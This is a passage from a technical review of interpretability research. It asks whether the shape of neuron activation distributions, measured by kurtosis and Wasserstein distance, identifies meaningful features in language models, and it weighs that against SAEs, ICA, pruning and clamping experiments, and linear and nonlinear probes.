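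Liu and Han also offer an explanation for the link between kurtosis and interpretability. They shortened the text before each token and measured how much context a direction needed to respond as strongly, relative to other directions, as it did with the full text. Directions with higher kurtosis needed less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Many of these directions respond to a single word or short phrase, which is easy to spot in a list of examples. A direction that depends on the topic of a whole page may be just as meaningful but harder to describe. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern for SAE features, which received higher interpretability scores if they were active on a narrower range of tokens. Kurtosis may therefore be a better predictor of how easy a direction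 is to explain than of whether the network uses it.

### The redundancy objection

Even if heavy tails mark features, measuring them may be pointless, because the standard feature methods already favour heavy-tailed directions. ICA does so explicitly, and SAEs do so through their sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the average size of a feature's activations. A feature that equals 1 on every token has the same mean square as one that equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, but the penalty on the rare feature is ten times lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 result that makes the connection formal. The search for a sparse dictionary with more features than dimensions can be rewritten as a search for directions that maximise the fourth power of the projections, which is equivalent to maximising kurtosis when the variance is fixed.

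Liu and Han's measurements support the objection. They rescaled every activation to the same length, then projected a million activations from each layer of their three models onto random directions, directions from public SAEs and their own ICA directions. The random projections were close to Gaussian. The SAE projections had clearly higher kurtosis, even though the SAEs were not trained to raise it, and the ICA projections had the highest.

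However, the directions found by the two methods overlap only partly. For the ICA directions that the experts labelled, the median cosine similarity to the nearest SAE direction was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the model. The closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2 Small would typically score only about 0.15, so the overlap is more than expected by chance. Some ICA directions had no close match. They could be features that the SAE missed, combinations of several SAE features, or artefacts of the ICA fit, and the similarity scores alone are not enough to tell which.

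Comparing ICA with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks directions by variance, helps show what the shape of the distribution adds. Liu and Han trained probes to recognise topics and other labelled properties from only the few most relevant directions. Probes using ICA directions consistently beat those using PCA directions and were competitive with those using SAE features. When ICA keeps every dimension, it describes the same space as PCA with different axes, so an unrestricted linear probe could do equally well with either. ICA therefore helps by concentrating the relevant information in fewer directions.

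The researchers also deleted the directions most associated with one topic and checked whether this degraded the probe for that topic more than the probes for the others. ICA separated the topics better than the SAEs did when they deleted a small or medium number of directions. When they deleted many, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better. One reason is that ICA can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions (768 in GPT-2 Small), while an SAE can have tens of thousands. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, ICA can't separate them all.

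ICA takes much less computation than training SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens to train each SAE, while ICA needed one million activations per layer. But on raw activations, ICA met the usual convergence test in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Rescaling the activations to equal length raised this to 8, and accepting a fit when 95% of the directions had settled raised it to 10. So even though ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, one source of non-Gaussianity, the variation in activation length between tokens, has to be removed before it finds much of interest.

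SAEs have a similar problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs in which the direction associated with massive activations bypassed the dictionary. This raised the interpretability scores of the most important features in several models. In Pythia-1.4B, the average rose from 0.551 to 0.732 when one language model wrote the feature descriptions and another tested them, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two swapped roles. Accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point. The extreme values had therefore affected which features the SAEs learned without helping much with classification.

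Where one measures the tail also matters, because an SAE's encoder sets weak responses to zero, which creates a heavy tail even if the direction underneath is meaningless. For example, if a projection is exactly Gaussian and the encoder keeps only the amount by which it exceeds its 99th percentile, the result has an excess kurtosis of about 450. High kurtosis in an SAE's feature activations is therefore weak evidence that the features are real. The projection onto the feature's direction, before any cut-off, is a fairer test, and Liu and Han used it.

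### Neurons in disguise

The redundancy objection depends on learned dictionaries finding structure that individual neurons do not reveal. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) gives evidence that they do in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Automated tests rated 100 randomly chosen SAE features as significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons, which typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

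But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that dictionary features often closely match single neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They looked for features whose read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

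The neuron features were also the most reliable part of the dictionary. Two transcoders with 32,000 features were trained from different random seeds, and 78% of the features that appeared in both were neuron features, compared with 48% for transcoders with a million features. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input about as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features matched it poorly. In one of two training setups, many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting directions. These features would have had heavy tails because they were active on few tokens, but they were not a stable description of the network.

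This changes the redundancy objection for late MLP layers, because much of what the dictionary reliably finds is already available in the neurons, whose histograms can be computed without training a dictionary. Ranking neurons by how heavy their tails are might then replace part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this, since they did not measure skewness or kurtosis. A test would need a fairly small transcoder, because a large one leaves few unmatched neurons for comparison. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 features already matched 78% of the neurons, and one with 256,000 matched 93%.

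Their results suggest that the tail is the right part of a neuron's distribution to look at. Texts that activated a neuron most strongly had about as much in common as those that activated a transcoder feature. Texts sampled from the neuron's whole range of activations had noticeably less in common. Neuron features fired on a subset of the contexts that activated their neurons, about a third as often. This fits the idea that a neuron's largest activations come from one feature while its smaller ones mix several, and it helps explain why *Scaling Monosemanticity* found neurons hard to interpret. A single kurtosis score for the whole distribution would show that the tail is heavy but not where it begins.

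Dictionaries still found some things that neurons did not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. A probe on the chosen neuron nevertheless separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly. Each phrase is rare, so its feature should have a heavy tail, but along a direction that no single neuron follows. Neuron histograms would miss this tail, and finding it requires a search over directions, which dictionaries and ICA provide.

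### Kurtosis without activations

Avrahamy and colleagues compute a neuron's vocabulary kurtosis from its weights, without using activations. They measure it over one score per word in the vocabulary rather than one value per token of text, so a heavy tail means that the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few words, whether or not it is often active.

In OLMo-7B, the median neuron already known to encode one concept was at the 95th percentile for vocabulary kurtosis, slightly higher than in Llama-2-7B. In a newer OLMo model, vocabulary kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learns. Gurnee and colleagues had used a similar measure to sort neurons by their effect on predictions. Neurons with high vocabulary kurtosis promoted a set of related words if their skewness was positive and suppressed such a set if it was negative.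 In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, promoting neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the end.

Avrahamy and colleagues use vocabulary kurtosis in a search method called ROTATE, which looks for several concepts within one neuron. It rotates the neuron's weight vector to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original direction. It then hides the words responsible for the tail and repeats the search, up to 50 times. Each direction it finds is called a "channel" and should represent one concept.

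A language model wrote a description of each of ROTATE's channels, and the researchers tested whether texts that fitted the description activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. They did for 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for the best-matching SAE features. In another test, the model put a neuron's content into words. Removing a channel from the neuron's output weights reduced the appearance of that channel's words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel slightly increased it. These tests matter because a search for high kurtosis will find some heavy-tailed direction in almost anything, and word rankings alone do not connect the channels to the neuron. In Gemma 2 2B, the top words of a typical channel ranked about 122,000th out of 256,000 in the original neuron's scores, roughly where randomly chosen words would rank.

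Outliers also cause trouble for ROTATE. Some vocabulary entries rarely occur in training and end up with extreme vectors, and ROTATE kept converging on these "glitch tokens" until the researchers excluded them. The method also cannot find neurons that work in some way other than promoting or suppressing particular words. Gurnee and colleagues described one such neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its direct effect on the word scores varied less from word to word than that of any other neuron in the model, but its output was large enough to change how the final normalisation step scaled everything else. Raising its activation made the model less confident in its predictions while leaving their order mostly unchanged.

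## Has distribution shape picked out important neurons that other methods overlooked?

The universal neurons of GPT-2 fit the simple picture of a neuron that stays inactive until one rare thing appears. Sawmya and colleagues instead studied neurons whose activation histograms are irregular, sometimes with several peaks, and asked whether a model depends on them more than on other neurons. They named these Wasserstein neurons, after the statistic used to find them.

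The researchers scored each neuron by the Wasserstein distance between its standardised pre-activations and a Gaussian. Most neurons looked roughly Gaussian, but every MLP contained a few irregular ones. This distance separated the irregular neurons from the rest better than the other measures the researchers considered, such as entropy. In the layer of Pythia-1.4B that they followed through training, all the neurons started nearly Gaussian, and the irregular ones emerged within about 10 billion tokens. The score has no natural cut-off, so a "Wasserstein neuron" is one that scores in the top few percent of its layer.

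### Mapping difficulty

Sawmya and colleagues think these neurons are irregular because they have a difficult job, which is to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They measure this with a quantity called mapping difficulty. For input vectors xᵢ and a neuron's outputs yᵢ = w · xᵢ, it is the average over all pairs of inputs of

(|yᵢ − yⱼ| / N_y) ÷ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / N_x)

where N_x is the largest distance between any two inputs and N_y is the median distance between two outputs. Suppose two input vectors are a tenth of the maximum distance apart, but the neuron's outputs for them differ by three times the median. That pair contributes 3/0.1 = 30 to the average. Dividing by the median puts neurons with different output ranges on the same scale. The mean would work less well, because the widely separated pairs that matter most here would inflate it.

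Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance correlate closely, but part of the correlation follows from how they are defined. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs. If those inputs were all equally far apart, a neuron's mapping difficulty would depend only on the ratio of the mean gap between its outputs to the median gap, which is a measure of shape. That ratio is 1.18 for Gaussian outputs and about 2.2 for outputs that form two Gaussian humps ten standard deviations apart, with 90% of tokens in one and 10% in the other. The correlation is therefore only limited evidence that irregular neurons have a special function.

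### The pruning test

Pruning a neuron means setting some of its weights to zero. In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues pruned only the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each MLP layer. They used SparseGPT, which uses sample text to choose which weights to remove. For comparison, they pruned the same number of neurons chosen at random, by highest mean output, by highest variance or by largest average weights.

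Pruning the Wasserstein neurons worsened the model's predictions the most, and the gap widened as more weights were removed. The model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, trivia, arithmetic and reasoning collapsed when 95% or more of these neurons' weights were removed, while pruning random neurons just as heavily left most of these abilities intact.

Ranking neurons by distribution shape did better than several simpler rankings and picked out different neurons. In one Pythia layer, only one neuron in the top 3% for Wasserstein distance was also in the top 3% for weight size. But the comparison did not include skewness or kurtosis, so it supports looking at shape without showing which measure of shape to use.

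The test also doesn't separate how much the model depends on a neuron from how hard it is to reproduce that neuron's outputs with few weights. Pruning makes a neuron's outputs more Gaussian, so it changes an irregular neuron's outputs more. Pruning an irregular neuron could therefore cause more damage even if that neuron is no more important than its neighbours.

Sparing Wasserstein neurons from pruning made Llama-2-7B worse at predicting text than pruning all neurons equally, though it should have helped if these neurons are especially valuable. Sawmya and colleagues removed 80% of the model's weights in both cases, pruning the other neurons a little more to make up for the spared ones. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, was 33.3 with equal pruning and 40.4 when the top 3% of neurons kept all their weights.

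### Removing only the negative values

Kong and colleagues looked for a more specific function. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative pre-activation. Most recent language models use smoother activation functions, such as SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e^(−a)), which gives about −0.27 at −1, −0.14 at −3 and −0.03 at −5. Negative pre-activations can therefore affect the output, although very negative ones have almost no effect.

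In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama, this output is multiplied by a second weighted sum, so a negative value also reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes neurons that strengthen a direction in the residual stream when the gate is positive but weaken it when the gate is slightly negative. The paper notes that smooth activation functions are often seen as essentially ReLU, which outputs zero for all negative inputs.

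In models with smooth activation functions, Kong and colleagues found that the irregularities of Wasserstein neurons were concentrated in the negative half of the histogram. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, had already linked these negative values to syntactic and structural tokens. The full study tested the link by setting negative pre-activations to zero in the top 1% of neurons in each layer, leaving positive ones unchanged.

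The researchers applied the same clamp to two control groups. The first was an equal number of random neurons. The second was the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, a group they expanded until perplexity was as high as with the Wasserstein neurons clamped. For the benchmark tests, this took 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. The second control matters because a model that predicts text badly may also do badly on grammar tests. If two models have the same perplexity but only one does badly on the grammar tests, general damage does not fully explain the result.

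The grammar tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs near the fence bark" and "the dogs near the fence barks", and measure how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE) has about 350,000 pairs covering three kinds of grammatical dependency, and BLiMP has 67,000 pairs in 13 broader categories. The last row for each model below is the average score on eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

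| Model | Test | Unmodified | Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | Other tasks | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | Other tasks | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
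| | Other tasks | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Clamping random neurons lowered the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, the other two interventions produced a double dissociation, meaning that each damaged a different ability. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons brought TSE accuracy close to guessing and did less harm to the other tasks. The matched control harmed the other tasks more and slightly raised TSE accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in grammar scores alone, which could just mean that the grammar tests were more fragile.

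Qwen does not show the same pattern. Clamping its Wasserstein neurons lowered its TSE score by 6.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the control, but it also reduced performance on the other tasks slightly more than the control did. The extra damage was still larger on grammar, but there is no double dissociation.

Even in Llama, the neurons seem to support some grammatical dependencies much more than others. Clamping them lowered performance by 29 points on TSE but by less than 4 on BLiMP. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error rate by about 20 points on the part of TSE that tests words such as "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. On BLiMP, the early layers mattered most for subject–verb agreement and for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader has to fill in.

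### How the negative values might work

Other experiments suggest a mechanism. Compared with the matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons in Llama made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. In Pythia-1.4B, Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that one Wasserstein neuron separated most relative to the distance between their inputs. Most of these pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower than the other.

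This pattern was less common in Llama, where the most strongly separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. Grammar suffered more in Llama layers with more pairs of negative values, but the clamp itself contributes to that correlation. It sets both values in such a pair to zero, which removes their difference, whereas a pair with one positive value stays separated. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive.

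They also found that zeroing the positive values of the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so the negative values account for only part of what these neurons do. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons raised Llama's perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. The researchers conclude that the sign of an output matters as well as its size. However, reversing a value changes it by twice as much as zeroing it, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of sign.

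In Pythia-1.4B, clamping the same 5% of neurons at successive points in training damaged the model's grammar more as those neurons' activation histograms became less Gaussian. Some increase was inevitable, because a barely trained model has learned little grammar that clamping could damage. But the control groups showed little or no such trend, which makes it less likely that the model was just becoming more fragile overall.

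The experiment shows that a group of neurons selected by shape has an unusual role in grammar, but some other property that tends to accompany irregular shape could be responsible. Neither control group matches the Wasserstein neurons on mean, variance or how often they are negative. The matched control also comes from the opposite end of the same ranking and contains 20 to 50 times as many neurons.

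### One clear meaning or many?

Sawmya and colleagues call Wasserstein neurons "entangled", which seems to contradict the research on universal neurons and the kurtosis search by Avrahamy and colleagues. They would conflict if "entangled" meant that a neuron combines many unrelated features, because that should make its histogram more Gaussian.

But mapping difficulty measures something else, and a neuron can be "entangled" in this sense while having one clear meaning. Two input vectors that differ mainly in a single feature are close together overall, yet a neuron aligned with that feature gives them very different outputs, so it can score highly. Some of the Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues examined in Pythia-1.4B fit this description. One separates "and" from other tokens, another separates numerals and a third separates past-tense verbs. These examples were chosen because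 they were easy to interpret, so they do not show how common such neurons are.

Sawmya and colleagues offer other evidence for entanglement. They sorted a layer's inputs into 16 clusters and gave each cluster its own pruned copy of the weights. Within clusters, the outputs of 98% of the Wasserstein neurons became more Gaussian, and the median fall in Wasserstein distance was 42%. The researchers interpret this as disentangling the neurons. But the outputs of a neuron that detects a single feature could also become more Gaussian, if the clustering puts most of the tokens with that feature together.

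Another of their results counts against the idea that irregular neurons combine several distinct groups of inputs. The researchers estimated how many Gaussians it took to describe each neuron's histogram, then measured how much the neuron benefited from the separate copies. The number of Gaussians explained at most 0.1% of the variation in this benefit. The histogram's Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian predicted the benefit better than the estimated number of Gaussians, the mean or the variance did.

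The conflict is also smaller than it looks because the two lines of research often select different neurons. In Kong and colleagues' rankings for Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% by Wasserstein distance shares most of its neurons with the top 1% by mapping difficulty, but fewer with the lists for skewness and kurtosis. In four of the 32 layers, the shares are:

| Layer | Mapping difficulty | Absolute skewness | Absolute excess kurtosis |
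|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 45% | 15% |
| 6 | 91% | 69% | 38% |
| 16 | 89% | 58% | 37% |
| 32 | 90% | 39% | 17% |

Kurtosis agrees least because it responds strongly to a few extreme tokens, while Wasserstein distance depends on how much of the distribution would have to move, and how far, to match a Gaussian. A neuron with Gaussian outputs except for one token in 1,000 that lies 20 standard deviations from the mean has an excess kurtosis of about 80 but a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.14. A neuron that splits tokens evenly between two values has an excess kurtosis of −2 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.54. The two measures therefore rank these neurons in opposite orders.

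Kong and colleagues repeated their Llama experiment with neurons selected by mapping difficulty and again found a disproportionate loss of grammar. This was to be expected, since 80% to 91% of the neurons were the same, depending on the layer. The discovery therefore didn't strictly require a histogram, although Wasserstein distance is simpler to compute because it needs only the neuron's outputs. They did not repeat the experiment with neurons selected by skewness or kurtosis, and the result might be quite different because those lists overlap so little with the original one.

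A neuron can also have a clear meaning at each end of its histogram. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose pre-activations have a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, around 3.5 to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "whispered", and its lowest, around −7, fall mostly on "is" and "are". A researcher who looked only at the highest values would miss the second group.

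However, the second group may have little effect on the model. This neuron's activation function is GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. GELU gives about −0.05 at the neuron's mean pre-activation and almost exactly zero at −7. The neuron's output on "is" therefore hardly differs from its output on a typical token, even though the pre-activations are almost five standard deviations apart. Interventions such as the clamp are needed because a pre-activation histogram can show a difference that nearly disappears in the neuron's output.

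### Which methods had overlooked these neurons?

Kong and colleagues were responding to the common practice of labeling a neuron by the texts that produce its highest positive activations. That practice ignores the negative half of the histogram, but not all neuron research follows it. For instance, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) marks each neuron in its circuits as positive or negative.

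Nothing in the design of probes or SAEs makes them miss negative activations. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the MLP's inputs, so a linear probe on those inputs could reproduce it exactly, including its negative values. Kong and colleagues accept that SAEs can in principle detect negative activations, and they cite studies that used SAEs to find grammatical features. But they did not run a probe or an SAE on the same tasks, so they cannot show that either would have missed what they found.

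Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) also looked for the parts of language models that handle grammar, investigating in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* whether different syntactic phenomena depend on shared or distinct components. If the units they identified are mostly Wasserstein neurons, then distribution shape would be an easier way to find a known group. If not, there would be a stronger case that shape can pick out neurons other methods overlooked.

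So far, the evidence best supports using distribution shape to choose which neurons to study. A ranking based on shape, with no information about grammar, led to a small group of neurons that had a large and fairly specific effect on grammar in two of three models. The finding came from a part of the histogram that many researchers had ignored, but it does not show that the histogram contained information a probe could not have extracted.

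### A comparison with an existing selection method

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method based on activation distributions against an established method for finding language-specific neurons. The first method compares histograms of a neuron's activations in seven languages, measured after the SiLU function. It assigns the neuron to a language if that language's histogram overlaps little with the others. The established method counts how often the neuron is positive in each language and selects neurons that are positive mainly in one or a few.

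To test the selections in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average in the other languages. On Wikipedia text, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by histogram caused 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the model's predictions in the target language. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations caused about 1% as much damage as shifting the chosen ones, so the size of the shift does not explain the result.

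The contrast was greatest for English. The established method found 61 English neurons, and replacing their activations raised the model's loss on English by 0.004. The histogram method found 188, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.47. About 70% of these 188 neurons had a negative average activation on English text, which the study presents as evidence that negative activations carry important information.

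The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that many of the 188 neurons are "not English" neurons, which are nearly off in English and on in the other languages. Across all 188, the mean activation was 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages. This would also explain why setting them to zero did almost no harm to English, since zero is close to their usual value there. The established method misses such neurons because they are positive in six of the seven languages, but a researcher could find them without using negative values by looking for languages in which a neuron is unusually inactive.

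It is also unclear how much the histograms' shape contributed. The method selected neurons whose histograms overlapped by no more than about 40%. Two Gaussians of equal width overlap by that much when their means are 1.7 standard deviations apart, so a neuron can qualify on a difference in means alone. The main comparisons were with methods based on how often a neuron's activation is positive. Ranking neurons by the difference in their means would have been a more demanding test.

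When the researchers also tried the Wasserstein distance between languages in place of the overlap, with the same number of neurons, the average damage to the target language fell from 1.20 to 0.62. The Wasserstein distance did worse because they computed it on raw activations, which favoured neurons with a large range. Sawmya and colleagues had avoided this problem by standardising each neuron's outputs first. Three other measures of how distinct the histograms were, none of which depends on the scale of the activations, selected almost the same neurons as the overlap and worked about as well.

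## What can distribution shape show that a linear probe or a single feature direction cannot?

The histogram method for finding language neurons may have worked mostly because of differences in means, and linear probes can learn only from such differences. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that some linear predictor can beat a constant guess, which gives every input the same answer, if and only if the mean activation differs between classes.

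The theorem covers predictors of the form b + w · h, where h is the activation, and all convex losses, including the logistic loss used to train most probes. The first half follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, the probe's average loss is therefore at least its loss at the class mean. When the class means are all equal, this lower bound is the loss of a constant guess.

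The second half follows from the gradient of the average logistic loss at the best constant guess. For a yes-or-no label, the gradient with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the share of positive examples and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. Unless the means are equal, moving the weights a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

A linear probe trained by logistic regression can't use differences in variance, tails or the number of peaks to separate two classes with the same mean. Suppose two equally likely classes have projections onto some direction that follow N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Logistic regression learns a slope of zero and gives every example a probability of 50%. The best single threshold assigns everything above 1.57 to the wide class, which is right for 94% of the narrow class but only 30% of the wide one, or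 62% overall. Assigning everything with |x| > 1.57 to the wide class is right for 88% and 60%, or 74% overall, and no classifier using only this projection can do better.

The single threshold beats guessing because the theorem applies only to convex losses, and the number of errors is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar caution about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Equal means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. But when the means are equal, a fully fitted logistic probe gets exactly 0.5 on its training data because it gives every example the same score.

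One of their cases involves chest X-rays, where patients with a chest tube are much more likely to have a collapsed lung. Suppose that one coordinate of an image model's activations rises by 10 for a collapsed lung and falls by 6 for a chest tube. With invented but convenient proportions, the values are:

| | Lung not collapsed | Lung collapsed | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
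| No chest tube | 0 (80% of patients) | 10 (20%) | 2 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Chest tube | −6 (20%) | 4 (80%) | 2 | 16 | −1.5 |

The two groups' distributions have the same mean and variance and differ only in shape. A logistic probe for chest tubes learns nothing, but the coordinate itself has an AUROC of 0.64, and a threshold at 2 is right 80% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate separates the groups perfectly.

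In the real data, the researchers made the two groups' means equal with LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem. Chest-tube status remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that linear probes can miss a concept almost entirely across the whole dataset but detect it within each class of another task. In both cases, though, the researchers had edited the activations to hide the concept from linear probes. In an unedited network, exactly equal means would be a coincidence, so a linear probe will usually detect the concept at least weakly.

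### Why a nonlinear probe is the fair rival

A quadratic probe uses the coordinates and also their squares and products. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), the log-odds of the wide class are (4/9)x² − ln 3. A logistic regression with x² as an extra input can learn this exactly and reach the same 74% accuracy. The theorem explains why the extra input helps, since its mean differs between the classes (1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide one).

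A polynomial probe of degree k can detect a difference between classes in any moment up to the kth, including averages of products of coordinates. The chest-tube example needs degree 3. Distinguishing a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability from a standard Gaussian needs degree 4, because their first three moments are the same. Skewness and kurtosis depend on the first four moments, so a fourth-degree probe can detect any difference in them between classes.

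*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) derives the best quadratic probe for multivariate Gaussian classes from their means and covariance matrices. A linear probe is enough if the covariance matrices are equal, but otherwise the best boundary is quadratic.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a reason to prefer polynomials to other nonlinear probes. Rotating, stretching or shifting a model's final-layer activations need not change its output, so a family of probes should find the same properties before and after such a change. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families formed by weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, only the polynomials up to a given degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

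When a histogram separates two classes that a linear probe cannot, the next step is to try a nonlinear probe. But a nonlinear probe can learn a task on its own from information that the network doesn't make easily available, so researchers use control tasks to check for this.

### The data-processing argument

There is a more general objection. Any statistic of an activation vector, such as the kurtosis of its coordinates, is a function of that vector. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot carry more information about a label y than the vector does:

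I(T(h); y) ≤ I(h; y)

Here I is mutual information and T is the statistic. Belrose and colleagues apply the same inequality to the network, whose output cannot contain more information about a concept than its hidden state does.

The inequality is correct, but it concerns what one could extract with unlimited data and computation. Belrose and colleagues point out that a vector could in principle contain encrypted information that no practical probe could read. A statistic can make information easier to use without adding any. In the example with two variances, x² has as much mutual information with the class as x, but logistic regression is right 50% of the time with x and 74% with x².

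In a practical example from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), MLP probes did no better than chance after one attempt to erase a sensitive attribute from a model's representations, but a support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the MLPs did about as well as the support vector machine. Reducing the dimensions can't have added information, so the MLPs had failed at first because they were hard to train. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise notes that existing nonlinear erasure methods leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or just harder to recover.

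Shape may still help in practice, possibly by reducing the number of labels needed. A full quadratic probe on Llama-3-8B's 4,096 coordinates has a weight for each of about 8.4 million squares and products. Comparing the variance of two classes along a known direction requires estimating only one number per class. A method such as ICA might even find the direction without labels. In the two-variance example, the pooled distribution along that direction has an excess kurtosis of 1.92, so ICA could identify it if the other directions were Gaussian. A few labelled examples would then show what the direction distinguishes.

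But probes do not always need many labels. Zhu and Khalili restrict the quadratic part of their smallest probe to the product of two projections, which takes 8,192 weights instead of millions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares several kinds of probe and reaches the conclusion in its title.

A simple statistic might also generalise better than a fitted probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for the truth of medical statements on textbook-style language, then tested them on other styles. On the style furthest from the textbooks, a probe that used the difference between the class means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.070 in AUROC. However, this is evidence only for means. Skewness and kurtosis might generalise worse because a few extreme values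 can dominate them.

### Statistics over many inputs

The data-processing argument applies only to a statistic of one activation. A neuron's kurtosis over a million tokens is computed from many activations, and it describes the model rather than an input. It can show that a neuron is nearly always off and occasionally very active, but not whether a given token is in French.

The histogram also doesn't show which tokens produced which values. Randomly shuffling a neuron's values among the tokens would leave the histogram unchanged, even though the values would no longer be related to the text.

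Statistics over the tokens of one text are an intermediate case, and their advantage depends heavily on the method they are compared with. Many probes first average the activations of all the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, with independent values that follow N(0, 1) in one kind of text and N(0, 9) in the other. The average of the 20 values has a mean of zero in both cases, and its standard deviation is still three times as large in the second as in the first. A classifier that sees only this average can therefore be right at most 74% of the time, the same as with one token. A classifier that uses the variance across the 20 tokens is right more than 99.9% of the time.

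A measure of distribution shape can beat a probe on averaged activations without violating the data-processing inequality, because averaging discards information that the shape measure can still use. A probe that received all 20 activations, or the average of their squares, could do just as well. Such a result would still be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show that shape contains information that probes cannot find.

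### Onion representations

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that some small networks use a code that linear probes cannot read. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single vector, to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks whose memory vector had 48 to 1,024 coordinates all repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

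In the largest networks, each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace, a set of directions that stores the token at that position, as the researchers had first expected. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and stored each position's token at a different scale. The researchers call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off the token stored at the largest scale to reach the next.

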